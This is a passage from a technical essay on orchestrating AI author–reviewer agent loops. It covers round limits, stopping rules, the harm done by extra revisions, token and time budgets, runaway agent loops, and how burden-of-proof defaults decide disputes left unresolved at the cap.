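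Other recent measurements show a similar decline. In *Asuka-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on vague requests with several rounds of refinement, every model fixed a larger share of its failed tasks in round two than in round three. These rates are hard to compare because a model that fixes the easy tasks early has only hard ones left. *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues, 2026) allowed models five passes of unaided code repair and found that most of the problems they could fix at all were fixed within two.

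There is less evidence from loops with an actual reviewer agent. In *FormaTheoria*, the reviewer accepted 3 of 14 sections at the first review and all 14 within four rounds. This sample is too small to rule out disputes that can never be settled. If 10 per cent of sections could never settle, a set of 14 would still contain none of them about 23 per cent of the time. No one independently assessed the accepted sections, so some may have passed with errors.

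*HLER* (2026) describes a system that writes economics papers and has a reviewer agent score each draft from 1 to 10. Across 12 runs, the mean score rose from 4.8 to 5.9 after one revision and to 6.3 in the final drafts, and most runs converged after two or three iterations. The clarity score rose by 2.1 points, but the novelty score rose by only 0.3. A reviewer agent that keeps objecting to a paper's basic idea is probably raising a problem that revision cannot fix.

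### When another round does harm

A repair loop usually stops as soon as the tests pass, but an author–reviewer loop may have no such signal and can keep revising work that is already correct. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang measured this effect by making a small model revise its code three times on each of 30 repair tasks, whether or not the code already worked. With accurate test feedback, 82.0 per cent of programs were correct after one revision and 67.3 per cent after two. The share that had been correct at some point rose to 84.7 per cent, so the second revision fixed some programs but broke more.

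Their formula gives the point at which another round is expected to make the work worse. Let *q* be the chance that the current version is correct, *α* the chance that a revision repairs a wrong version, and *β* the chance that it breaks a correct one. Another round changes the chance of having a correct version by (1 − *q*)*α* − *qβ*, which is negative when *q* is greater than *α*/(*α* + *β*). For example, if a revision repairs 30 per cent of wrong drafts and breaks 10 per cent of correct ones, the break-even point is 75 per cent. If 80 per cent of drafts are already correct, another round repairs 6 per cent of all drafts and breaks 8 per cent, so the share that is correct falls to 78 per cent.

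The damage depends on whether the feedback describes the current code. In a further experiment, the team started a larger model from programs known to be correct. The model broke 34 of 135 programs when given an out-of-date failure report, against 4 of 135 with a current one. If a revision repairs 30 per cent of wrong versions in either case, it breaks as many programs as it repairs when 91 per cent of versions are already correct with current reports, or 54 per cent with old ones. Before counting a round, the orchestrator should check that each finding refers to the latest version.

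*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) found little harm from repeated rounds. It allowed a coding agent four rounds on each of 55 real software issues, and at most 2.9 per cent of rounds made the code worse. But the loop stopped calling the model once the code passed, so working code was never revised again. Of the later rounds that did run, 13 to 21 per cent changed nothing with Anthropic's Sonnet model, and 52 to 59 per cent changed nothing with its smaller Haiku. The two results together suggest that most of the harm comes from continuing after success, which a loop that relies on the reviewer agent's opinion may not recognise.

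The other danger is a mistaken objection. Jaiswal and colleagues gave five models buggy programs with a confident but wrong explanation of the fault. The models mostly identified the explanation as wrong when asked to judge it, but followed it when asked to repair the code.

The team then had another model give fresh wrong advice for up to five passes, and the models did not get better at resisting it. Most of the damaged programs failed to recover when the team removed the advice and allowed five more passes of unaided repair. These experiments used only programs that wrong advice had already damaged, so they do not show how often such damage occurs. But if the payment author gives in and adds an unsafe retry, raising the cap is a poor remedy, and the orchestrator needs the version from before that change.

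### New findings after round one

If a reviewer can raise new blocking findings in every round, the loop may never end, and the later findings may also be worse. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 items, which were code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed each item once. In the main multi-round condition, the reviewer then asked questions, a separate session answered as the author, and a fresh reviewer looked for further errors.

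The second look raised the average number of planted errors found per item from 2.64 to 3.03, and the average number of false alarms from 5.23 to 8.47. The F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of findings that are right, fell from 0.376 to 0.303. The second look added about nine false alarms for each new planted error it found, and in half the items it found no new errors. A second review with no knowledge of the first had the lowest F1 score, 0.263.

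Song's explanation is that a reviewer asked for more errors will invent them once it has found the obvious ones. The size of the effect is less certain, because Song counted genuine flaws as false alarms if they had not been planted. The items also stayed the same between reviews, whereas a revision in an author–reviewer loop can introduce faults that only a later review could find. In the Contrast Security run, the first attempt to close the email bypass broke other parts of the program, and a list of findings frozen at round one would have left out this damage.

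A complete freeze would also preserve the first review's mistakes. Song's single review found only 53 per cent of the planted errors, and six reviews missed the two critical vulnerabilities in Victoria's project.

A reasonable compromise is to let a new finding block after round one only if it concerns something that changed since the last review or comes with evidence the orchestrator can check, such as a failing test. The orchestrator records other late findings as non-blocking. If the payment reviewer decides in round three that the original ten-second wait is too short, the orchestrator records the comment and moves on. If the author agent adds a retry in round three that reuses one key for two different orders, that finding may block, because the code is new. Where a missed fault would have serious consequences, the designer can run several reviews before the author agent's first reply.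 These will probably produce as many false alarms as later reviews would, but the author agent can deal with them in one round.

### A fixed number or a stop when progress ends

Shrivastava's study (June 2026) is the most direct comparison of fixed round limits with rules that stop the exchange when progress ends. A writer agent answers a question from supplied passages, a critic agent comments, and the writer revises, for up to six rounds. The questions come from HotpotQA, a public dataset in which each answer requires facts from several passages.

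The full stopping rule applies four checks in a fixed order. It first stops the loop if the critic has approved the answer. Otherwise, it stops if the drafts are no longer changing in meaning, which requires a cosine similarity above 0.94 between consecutive drafts twice in a row. If neither condition holds, it stops if a judging model's score has not risen since the previous draft. The last check is the limit of six rounds. The rule cannot stop at the first draft because there is no earlier draft to compare it with.

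Shrivastava generated all six drafts for each question once, saved them, and calculated where each stopping rule would have ended the loop, so that chance differences between drafts would not be mixed with the effect of the rule. The same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote, criticised and judged the answers. Shrivastava tuned the thresholds on 20 questions and tested the rules on 60 others. The six-round baseline scored 0.670 out of 1.

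| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, compared with six rounds | Score, compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic approves | 6.0 | same | same |
| Drafts cease to change | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Fixed cap of three | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| All four checks | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best round chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

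The fixed cap saved more than the rule that compared drafts, with almost the same scores. The full rule stopped early but cost more than twice as much as the baseline because it called the judging model every round. The critic's approval never ended a loop before round six, so a design relying on approval alone would in effect have run to its cap every time.

Keeping the first draft was the cheapest option and scored highest among the rules that could work in practice. Its lead over the baseline could be due to chance, but it was the only practical rule that passed a formal test for being no more than 0.02 worse than the baseline. The judge's scores for the fixed cap and the draft-comparison rule varied too much to rule out a small loss.

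These results are weak evidence about how many rounds a dispute needs. One author ran one small model on questions with short answers, and Shrivastava notes that such questions leave little for revision to improve. The writer also never refuses a comment, so no finding is ever contested. The question of whether cypress and ajuga are both genera needed only a yes or no, but the writer's answer grew from 16 words to 162 over four rounds.

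The replay method is more widely useful. A team can let a sample of its own loops run for ten rounds, save every version and finding, and work out how the loops would have ended with caps of two, three or five rounds. The agents must not know the cap during the sample, because an agent that knows it is in the last round may behave differently.

Evidence from repair loops and the settling model suggests that a fixed cap of three rounds is a fair starting point for contested findings. It would be a bad limit for a long audit without a dispute, such as Abenhaïm's, which would have stopped with 85 of its 116 corrections still to come. A no-progress check can end some standoffs earlier, leaving the cap to end those it misses.

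### The last draft need not be the best

Most of the potential gain in Shrivastava's study came from choosing a different draft. Picking the highest-scoring round for each question gave an average score of 0.785, which was 0.115 above the last draft's average, and no practical rule came close to that.

Part of that gap is probably noise. The judging model scored each draft once, and the same score was used both to pick the winner and to measure its quality. Even among six equally good drafts, the highest score will tend to be a lucky one. If random variation in the scores had a standard deviation of 0.09, picking the highest of six would produce a gap of about 0.115 with no real difference in quality. The true gain is likely between zero and the reported figure.

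Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, avoided this problem by developing their system on 200 medical notes and testing it on 200 others. The system, at Massachusetts General Hospital, rewrites its own instructions for detecting a symptom in the notes, and it ran for seven iterations. In one version, a guiding agent told the system to try a different direction whenever the results failed to improve. In another, a selector agent let all seven iterations finish and picked the one with the best development score. The table gives F1 scores on the test notes.

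| Symptom | Iteration 1 | Iteration 7 | Guiding agent | Selector agent | Best iteration in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The selector beat the last iteration for every symptom. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), the group's account for general readers, draws the lesson "Let it run, then pick the best outcome." The figures support a narrower conclusion, because the selector picked iteration 1 all three times. Stopping there would have given the same scores without six more iterations. The selector also missed the better second iteration for brain fog. Brain fog appeared in only 3 per cent of the notes, or about six in a set of 200, so the development score was a weak guide.

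An orchestrator should therefore save every version with its findings and test results, and should not assume that the newest is the one to keep. Gao and colleagues tested a stricter form of this in 540 runs. In half of them, a gate accepted a revision only if it passed an extra set of tests, and otherwise kept the last good version. The gate eliminated the observed harm to programs that started out correct, but it also led to fewer repairs of programs that started out wrong.

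For the payment function, the version after round one is better than the original because it records the order number and changes nothing else. If the author agent later adds the retry and then removes it, the saved versions with and without it each have one open blocking finding, and both pass the tests. Choosing between them requires deciding whether the retry is safe, which can't be determined from the number of findings or the test results.

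## Keeping tokens and waiting time within a budget

The text that agents read in a loop uses more of the budget than saving every version of the work, which takes only disk space. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the orchestrator has to send everything the model needs each time, and the provider counts all of it toward token use. If both agents see the whole transcript, they read more in each round than in the one before.

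Let *B* be the number of tokens each agent starts with and *g* the number each round adds to the transcript. In round *r*, each agent reads *B* + (*r* − 1)*g* tokens. Over *R* rounds, the two agents together read 2*RB* + *gR*(*R* − 1) tokens. The first term is proportional to the number of rounds, and the second grows roughly with its square.

In the constructed payment case, suppose the instructions, the payment code and the files around it come to 20,000 tokens, and each round adds 6,000 tokens of findings, replies and revised code. The agents read 156,000 tokens in total over three rounds and 940,000 over ten, about six times as many for 3.3 times the rounds. If the dispute lasts eight rounds or more, the accumulated history makes up more than half of all the tokens read.

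The number of tokens read per settled dispute rises even faster. With the invented settling rates used earlier to compare round caps, the agents read about 74,000 tokens for each dispute settled in round one, 181,000 in round three and 783,000 in round five.

The formula assumes that each agent calls the model once per round, but agents usually make more calls than that. *FlowPlan* (2026) explains that a coding agent adds the result of every tool call to the conversation and then sends the whole conversation to the model again. A reviewer agent that opens five files one at a time makes six calls, so it reads its starting material six times in one round. The totals above are best treated as minimums.

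### Replacing the transcript with a shorter record

The orchestrator can instead start each agent afresh every round, giving it the current work and a list of the open disputes. If the list takes 2,000 tokens, each agent reads 22,000 tokens per round, however long the loop has run.

| Rounds | Whole transcript | Current work and list of disputes | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 156,000 | 132,000 | 15% |
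| 5 | 320,000 | 220,000 | 31% |
| 10 | 940,000 | 440,000 | 53% |

With a cap of three rounds, a short record saves little and leaves out things the agents may need. Listing only the open disputes can lead to the kind of oscillation that fresh sessions can cause. If the record gives only each side's latest position, it also omits the evidence and the failed fixes. For each dispute, the record should hold the requested change, both sides' reasons, any evidence and the fixes already tried. It should also have a line for each closed finding. The full log can stay in a file that the agents open when they need it.

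A long transcript can also lead an agent to finish too early. Rajasekaran (2026), in *Harness design for long-running application development*, reports that at Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 started to wrap up early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, the most text a model can take in at once. Summarising the conversation in place did not fix this. A reset, which starts a fresh agent with a written handover, did, but it added tokens, delay and complexity. The problem largely disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, and Rajasekaran dropped the resets. A reviewer agent with this problem might stop raising objections because it was running out of context, and the orchestrator could mistake that for agreement.

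### Cached input

Many providers store text that a model has recently processed and charge less for it when the next call begins with exactly the same text. This discount can change which of the two designs is cheaper. Over ten rounds with the whole transcript, the agents read 148,000 tokens for the first time and 792,000 that they have read before. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price (an assumed rate), the total cost is the same as for about 227,000 tokens at the normal price.

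The fresh-context design reads 440,000 tokens, and almost none of them can come from the cache if the author agent's edits begin near the top of the material. If the first 15,000 tokens stay the same in every round, the cost falls to the equivalent of 197,000 tokens at full price. Material that never changes should therefore come first and the list of disputes last. These figures exclude any extra charge for storing text in the cache. Stored text also expires, so resuming a loop after a long wait for a person may incur the full price again.

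Caching lowers only the price. As *FlowPlan* points out, the model still processes the same number of tokens, and the transcript takes up as much of its context as before.

### Several reviewers at once

Parallel reviewers increase token use because more agents read the transcript and each adds its findings to it. If *n* agents read everything, the total is *nRB* + *ngR*(*R* − 1)/2. Suppose the payment case has one author agent that adds 4,000 tokens per round and seven reviewer agents that each add 2,000. Then *g* rises from 6,000 to 18,000. The agents read 912,000 tokens over three rounds, nearly six times the figure for a single reviewer, and about 8.1 million over ten.

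A coordinator that merges duplicate findings keeps *g* down. Anthropic's coding software offers something similar with subagents, which work in their own contexts and return only a summary. But Anthropic notes that a subagent's requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, so what it reads still uses up the limit even if its summary is short.

### What reviews cost at Cloudflare

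Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised reviewer agents inspect each merge request, a proposed change to a codebase. A coordinator agent combines their findings and decides whether to approve the change. To avoid paying for the same material up to seven times, the system writes the shared description of the change to one file, and each reviewer opens only the parts of the change relevant to its speciality.

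Between March 10 and April 9, 2026, the system completed 131,246 reviews on 48,095 merge requests, an average of 2.7 each. The average review cost $1.19, or about $3.25 per merge request.

| | Cost per review | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0.98 | 3 min 39 s |
| 90th percentile | $2.36 | 6 min 27 s |
| 99th percentile | $4.45 | 10 min 21 s |

Small changes get fewer agents and a cheaper coordinator. Reviews of trivial changes averaged $0.20, and full reviews $1.68.

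These figures cover only the reviews. Engineers push the fixes separately, so the costs exclude revising the code and the durations exclude the time between reviews. The budget for an author–reviewer loop has to cover revisions as well as reviews. Another company's costs might also be higher, because three of Cloudflare's lighter reviewers use a model on its own platform, which it counts as free.

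Cloudflare reports that 85.7 per cent of its input came from the cache, but this figure appears to leave out text being written to the cache for the first time. With that text included, the share is about 72 per cent, based on the company's token table. Cloudflare credits this high share to the shared file and to using identical base instructions in every review. A small team with varied instructions probably won't match it.

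### Which side of the loop uses the tokens

In *Tokenomics*, Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026) ran ChatDev, a system whose agents play the roles in a small software company, on 30 programming tasks with GPT-5. The code review stage used an average of 59.4 per cent of the tokens, while writing the first version used 8.6 per cent. Input made up 53.9 per cent of all tokens, which they attribute to agents passing the same context back and forth.

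The 59.4 per cent includes the programmer agent's tokens as well as the reviewer's, because ChatDev's review stage is a dialogue in which the programmer also revises the code. The figure is therefore closer to the token use of a whole author–reviewer loop. The tasks were small programs written from scratch, such as a Fibonacci generator or a chess game. Salim and Khatoonabadi acknowledge that one system and one model may not be typical.

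Rajasekaran's figures show the opposite balance between writing and checking. Planner, generator and evaluator agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, built a browser-based music production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70.

| Round | Building | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $71.08, 127 min | $3.24, 8.8 min |
| 2 | $36.89, 62 min | $3.09, 6.8 min |
| 3 | $5.88, 10.9 min | $4.06, 9.6 min |

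Evaluation took 8 per cent of the money and 11 per cent of the time. Each round cost less than the one before because there was less left to build, even though reading costs rise as the conversation gets longer. In a loop like this, most of the cost of a false finding comes from the work it leads to. But in the payment case the author agent refuses to change anything, so nearly all the cost of another round comes from reading and arguing.

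Whether the evaluator is worth paying for depends on the task. In an earlier comparison using Opus 4.5, a single agent built a video game maker in 20 minutes for $9, but the game did not respond to the player. The full set of agents took 6 hours and $200 to build one that worked. Each setup ran only once, and the larger one also had a planner, so the difference cannot be attributed to the evaluator alone. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran found the evaluator unnecessary for tasks the generator could already do reliably.

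Token cost also varies with how maintainable the code under review is. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) ran four reviewer agents and one repair agent on 465 agent-written changes, using three models. They compared token cost with CodeHealth, a maintainability score from 1 to 10 produced by CodeScene, Borg's employer. For changes of the same size, each extra point was associated with 3.5 to 6.1 per cent fewer tokens. That compounds to a difference of roughly 22 to 35 per cent between a typical poor file and a typical good one.

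The reviewer agents took more turns on the poorer code but did not write more comments. The link between code quality and number of turns disappeared when the team adjusted for the size of the files the agents had to read. A budget based only on the number of changed lines will therefore be too small for a short change in a very long file, such as a three-line retry in a payment file.

### Runaway loops

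The most fitting example of a runaway dispute is fictional. In a mock incident report by Andrew Nesbitt, which Willison (2026) labels as hypothetical on his blog, two competing review agents argue over whether a software package is malicious until the finance department cuts them off after 340 comments and $41,255.

GetOnStack, a company promoting its own infrastructure for agents, reported that a loop between two agents cost $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the account. One agent asked another for help, the second asked for clarification, and the exchange ran unnoticed for 11 days. The costs listed for the four weeks ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to $25,658, and the summary leaves the remaining $21,000 or so unexplained. The loop is plausible, and a cap on rounds would have ended it on the first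 day.

In a first-hand report, Mumega describes a loop between a working agent and a supervising agent on May 9, 2026 that lasted about six hours and used some 1.19 billion tokens, according to the tools' own counters. The working agent kept delivering work and the supervisor kept acknowledging it, but they were proving variations of the same thing. The two agents never disagreed, so a detector that looked only for contested findings would have missed the loop.

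*400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight* is a developer's account of four cooperating agents that used about 400 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens over some 15 hours in May 2026. They made 5,080 requests, reading about 79,000 tokens and writing about 600 per request on average. The token formula predicts rereading on that scale, but the counts alone do not show whether the agents were stuck.

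A run can also use too many tokens before a person can react. Tech Trenches' *The Slot Machine That Codes* describes a bug report on Anthropic's public tracker in which subagents started further subagents, fifty levels deep. One session used four million tokens in under five minutes. This is one user's report. A limit on rounds would not have helped, because all of this could happen within a single turn.

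### Waiting time

The rounds of a dispute run in sequence, because the author agent cannot answer findings that don't exist yet. Even when reviewers run in parallel, each round has to wait for the slowest one to finish and for their findings to be merged. If a review takes Cloudflare's median of 3 minutes 39 seconds and the author agent needs six minutes to reply, three rounds take about 29 minutes and ten take about 97.

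Waiting once for a person can take longer than all of these rounds together. Before Cloudflare introduced its system, the median wait for a first review on its internal projects was often measured in hours. Suppose the person who can settle the payment dispute answers after four hours. In the settling model, round four has a 22 per cent chance of success, so an extra round of about ten minutes saves an average of 53 minutes of waiting. If only time mattered, extra rounds would remain worthwhile through round six, past the cap of three suggested earlier. But they also use tokens and can damage the work.

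Users can mistake a working loop for a broken one when it shows no output. Cloudflare found that users often cancelled reviews while a model was still thinking. Showing a message every 30 seconds that the model was still working almost eliminated the problem.

### Separate limits for tokens, money and time

Microsoft argues that a monthly spending cap is too coarse to stop a single bad run. Its TokenOps system instead controls the cost of each run while it is still going. No single call in a runaway run looks wrong, and the monthly bill does not show which run was responsible. The orchestrator needs limits for each loop and has to check them before every model call, because one round can contain hundreds of calls.

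Tokens and money need separate limits because one can rise without the other. A loop that reads mostly cached text may use many tokens for little money, while switching to a more expensive model raises the bill without adding tokens. Where the model runs on the company's own machines or under a flat subscription, a money limit might never trigger. Some costs involve no tokens. Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, describes a night in which repeated test runs used about $180 of his allowance on GitHub, which hosted his code. The test machines ran for 195 hours in total, which a token limit would not have counted, and he estimates that 1.7 to 2.5 million tokens were wasted.

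Time needs its own limit because a hung process may use neither tokens nor money. Cloudflare allows each reviewer five minutes, except the code quality reviewer, which gets ten because it reads more files. The whole set has 25 minutes. Cloudflare also ends any session that produces no output in its first 60 seconds. When a time limit cuts off a reviewer, the orchestrator should record an error, not a clean review.

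Past runs are a good basis for setting limits. Cloudflare's 25-minute limit is about 2.4 times its 99th-percentile duration, so it should rarely interrupt a review that is running normally. A single limit for all kinds of work is less useful. A $5 limit would stop about one in a hundred of Cloudflare's full reviews, but a trivial review could cost 25 times the average for its type before reaching it.

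The orchestrator should also reserve enough budget to finish the review. In the payment case, three rounds with the whole transcript use at least 156,000 input tokens and a closing review of the last revision uses another 38,000, so a limit of 160,000 would leave that revision unreviewed. Cloudflare does the same with time and does not retry a failed reviewer when less than two minutes of the overall allowance remain.

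The agents' time limit should pause while the loop waits for a person, or escalations could end as timeouts. The wait needs its own deadline, and the orchestrator needs an instruction for what to do with the payment function if nobody answers by then.

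## What each default outcome does, and who has to prove their case

The default outcome is the instruction for what happens when nobody answers. The agent it favors can win by repeating itself. The other agent has to persuade its opponent before the rounds run out, so it bears the burden of proof, whether or not the designer intended that.

### Five defaults and the payment retry

The table applies five possible defaults to the constructed payment case.

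| Default outcome | Who loses if nobody shows anything more | Result in the payment case |
|---|---|---|
| The author's latest draft is accepted | The reviewer agent | The function goes live without a retry |
| The reviewer's objection is upheld | The author agent | The shop refuses the function, or orders a retry |
| The previously accepted version stands | Whoever wants something different from that version | Depends on what the shop used before |
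| The best-scored draft is taken | Whoever the scoring method disagrees with | No retry, because no draft contains one |
| The work is held for a decision | Whoever needs the work soon | The function waits and the old arrangement continues |

If the default is to accept the latest draft, the reviewer agent must find the provider's documentation or persuade the author agent without it, while the author agent only has to repeat its answer. If the orchestrator applies this default to the whole work, it dismisses every other open finding along with the one about the retry, even a last-round finding about the card number in the log that nobody had argued against. Applying the default to each finding separately is safer.

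If the orchestrator upholds the objection, it can either refuse the function or order the author agent to add the retry. Refusing the function avoids double charges, but customers can't pay through it at all. Ordering the retry gives the shop code that the author agent considers unsafe. The reviewer agent's checklist asks only for a retry, so the author agent could comply without adding the unique key that might make it safe. If the default is to order the change, the loop needs another review of the result.

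In either case, the author agent has the harder claim to prove. It would have to show that the provider charges again for a repeated request, and the lack of information about this in the project's files is not evidence that it does.

If the default is to take the best-scored draft, the orchestrator can only choose among drafts that the author agent wrote, so the default is less impartial than it looks. In the payment standoff, none of those drafts has a retry, so the author agent wins on that point whoever does the scoring. The scoring method matters when the dispute oscillates and the log holds versions with and without the retry. A score based on the reliability checklist would favour the version with the retry, while the two would score equally on the tests.

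Holding the work also favours the side that prefers the old arrangement, which usually puts the author agent at a disadvantage. Until someone decides, the shop keeps whatever it had before, and if nobody ever decides, the orchestrator has in effect rejected the function.

### What the burden of proof decides in court

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows how much can depend on who has the burden of proof. Federal law requires school districts to write an individual education plan for each disabled child, and parents who think the plan is inadequate can request a hearing. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, requested one and asked the district to pay for his private school. The law did not specify which side had to prove its case.

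An administrative law judge decided the same dispute between parents and a school district twice, and each time the side with the burden of proof lost. After a three-day hearing, the judge found the evidence close, held that the parents bore the burden and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise", or evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents.

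The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, as the side seeking relief. It distinguished two meanings of "burden of proof". The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the evidence is closely balanced. The burden of production determines who has to present evidence at a given point in the proceedings. The Court started from the ordinary rule that the person who brings a claim must prove it, partly because that person usually wants to change the status quo.

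The Court thought the parents' best argument was that nobody should have to prove facts that only the opponent knows. It answered that the law already gave parents access to their child's records and a right to an independent evaluation. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in *Schaffer Ex Rel. Schaffer v. Weast*, accepted the ordinary rule but argued that policy, convenience and fairness can justify placing the burden elsewhere.

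An orchestrator's designer also has to consider which agent can get the evidence. If only the reviewer agent has web access, the author agent cannot look up the provider's documentation, so a default that requires the author to prove what the provider does sets a burden it cannot meet. The designer can move the burden of proof to the reviewer or give both agents the same access.

A judge uses the burden of proof to decide a case only when the evidence is evenly balanced, which the Supreme Court expected to happen in very few cases. Unlike a court, a loop without an arbiter has nobody to weigh the evidence, so the default decides every dispute still open at the cap, even when the evidence clearly favors one side. If the reviewer agent found the provider's page on repeated requests in round three and the author agent still refused, accepting the latest draft would let the author agent win against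 the evidence.

In *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010), an argument succeeds if it can withstand critical evaluation by a particular audience, which can be the respondent or a neutral third party. An author–reviewer pair has only the respondent unless the design provides an arbiter. Without one, the side that loses by default must get its opponent to concede, which is much harder than proving its case.

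A designer can soften this by stating in advance what evidence reverses the default. In the payment case, the rule might be that the function goes live without a retry unless the reviewer agent submits a passage from the provider's documentation stating that requests with the same key lead to a single charge. Ordinary software can check that the passage appears in the documentation, but not that it means what the agent claims.

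### "Keep the status quo" can mean opposite things

The ordinary legal rule favours the status quo, but an author–reviewer loop has two of them, the code the shop runs today and the current draft. The agent asking for a change from the baseline must justify it, so the author agent must justify its change if the baseline is the running code, and the reviewer agent must justify its objection if the baseline is the current draft. An orchestrator instructed to keep the status quo when the agents disagree can't tell from that instruction which of them wins.

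How much this matters depends on what the shop had before. The table varies that one fact in the constructed case.

| What the shop used before | Keep the existing system | Keep the current draft |
|---|---|---|
| No card payments | No function at all | New function, no retry |
| An older function that retries | The retry stays | The retry disappears |
| An older function that never retries | No retry, and no order number in the log | No retry, with the order number |

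In the middle row, the two readings give opposite answers to the disputed question. In the bottom row, the reviewer agent loses the dispute over the retry under both readings, but keeping the existing system also discards the order-number repair that both agents had accepted. This is another reason to apply the default to each finding and not to the whole file.

The current draft is a poor baseline when a dispute oscillates, because the draft changes every round. If the author agent adds the retry in round one, removes it in round two and adds it again in round three, the final draft includes the retry under a cap of three rounds but not under a cap of two. The risk of charging a customer twice would then depend on a cap chosen to save tokens.

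The law on school plans has a separate rule that keeps the child in the current placement while a dispute is pending. An orchestrator that sends disputes to an arbiter needs a similar rule for which version the shop uses in the meantime, and it can differ from the rule for who loses in the end.

### Wikipedia's exceptions to its own default

Wikipedia's consensus policy, as of May 2024, avoids some of this ambiguity by specifying which version to keep. When editors can't agree on whether to add, change or remove material, they usually keep the article as it was before the proposal or disputed edit. Disputed article titles return to the most recent stable title or, if there has never been one, to the title the first major contributor used once the article was no longer a stub (a very short entry). This last rule applies when there is no earlier version to return to, as in the top row of the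 table.

The policy lists exceptions to the usual result. If editors cannot agree about contentious material on a living person, they often remove it, even when it was already in the article. They must remove suspected copyright violations immediately, and disputed external links stay out until editors agree to include them. In each case, the editors who want the material have to persuade the others. A plausible reason for the biography exception is that the person a false claim would harm is usually not part of the discussion, although the policy does not say so.

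Wikipedia's *What "no consensus" means*, an essay without the force of policy, gives further exceptions. If editors cannot agree that a block on a user was appropriate, an administrator should lift it. If they cannot agree on a section of a policy, they should remove it, because policy is supposed to reflect agreement.

A customer who might pay twice is in a similar position to the subject of a biography, because neither agent directly represents the customer. A rule like the one for biographies of living people would keep the retry out of the function until someone showed it was safe, even if the shop's older function already had one.

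The answer changes if the burden of proof falls on whoever wants an exception to the rules. An editor argued for this on Wikipedia's consensus talk page (*Consensus/Archive 20*), complaining that long disputes usually end without consensus, so that keeping the status quo creates exceptions to the site's own rules. In the payment case, the reliability checklist requires a retry on every network call, so the author agent is asking for an exception. But the author agent's instructions forbid charging anyone twice, and under that rule the reviewer agent is asking for one. The principle is useful only if the designer has already ranked the rules.

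### A separate burden for each premise

The disagreement about the retry rests on several claims, and one agent need not carry the burden of proof on all of them. Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, built a formal model, and a program based on it, that assigns the burden separately for each premise. The model shows exactly where a default enters the argument, but it does not define when a dialogue ends, so it can't replace a stopping rule.

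The model has three kinds of premise. An ordinary premise always needs support. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then the side that relied on it must support it. An exception defeats the argument only if the opponent produces evidence for it.

Suppose the reviewer agent argues that the payment call should retry because a brief network failure loses a sale and the provider ignores duplicate requests. The author agent questions the claim about the provider, and neither agent has the provider's documentation.

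| How the rules treat the claim about the provider | Who must produce the document | The reviewer agent's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary premise: the provider ignores repeats | Reviewer agent, even if nobody asks | Fails |
| Assumption: the provider ignores repeats | Reviewer agent, once the author agent asks | Fails |
| Exception: the provider does not ignore repeats | Author agent | Stands |

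The three rows have the same facts and differ only in how the premise is labeled. If the loop has no written rules, that label depends on the wording the agents happen to use.

Gordon and colleagues describe two theories of when a critical question requires an answer, and either could govern how an author agent must respond to a reviewer agent. In the "shifting burden" theory, asking the question is enough, and the argument fails until its proponent answers. In the "backup evidence" theory, the questioner must support the question before anyone has to respond. Under the first theory, a reviewer agent could keep a loop going indefinitely by asking what happens if one component after another breaks. Under the second, the author agent would not have to answer real concerns that the reviewer agent can't yet demonstrate. Gordon and colleagues suggest treating different questions differently, which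 their distinction between assumptions and exceptions allows.

Designers already make this choice in their instructions, often without mentioning a burden of proof. Cloudflare comes close to demanding backup evidence when it tells its security reviewer not to report theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions, or problems in code that the change doesn't affect.

The model also lets the designer set how strong a case must be. Suppose the payment dispute has one argument for the retry, that it avoids lost sales, and one against it, that it can cause double charges. Suppose also that the premises of both hold and nobody has ranked one argument above the other. The table applies Gordon and colleagues' three proof standards to this case.

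| Proof standard | What a claim needs | "Add the retry" | "Leave it out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one sound argument for it | Passes | Passes |
| Best argument | A sound argument that outranks every sound argument against it | Fails | Fails |
| Dialectical validity | At least one sound argument for it and none against | Fails | Fails |

Here "sound" means only that the premises hold under the model's rules. None of the standards settles the dispute by itself. If the designer ranks the ban on double charges above the retry checklist, leaving the retry out passes the best-argument standard and adding it fails. Without a ranking, the result depends on which claim has to pass. Under dialectical validity, the function goes live without a retry if "add the retry" has to pass, and with one if "leave it out" does.

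Gordon and colleagues do not claim that these standards match the ones courts use. They are useful for an orchestrator because the designer has to write down the claim that needs proof. "The function is safe to release" puts the burden of proof on the author, while "the missing retry is a serious fault" puts it on the reviewer, even though both sound like descriptions of the same review.

### What existing software does at the limit

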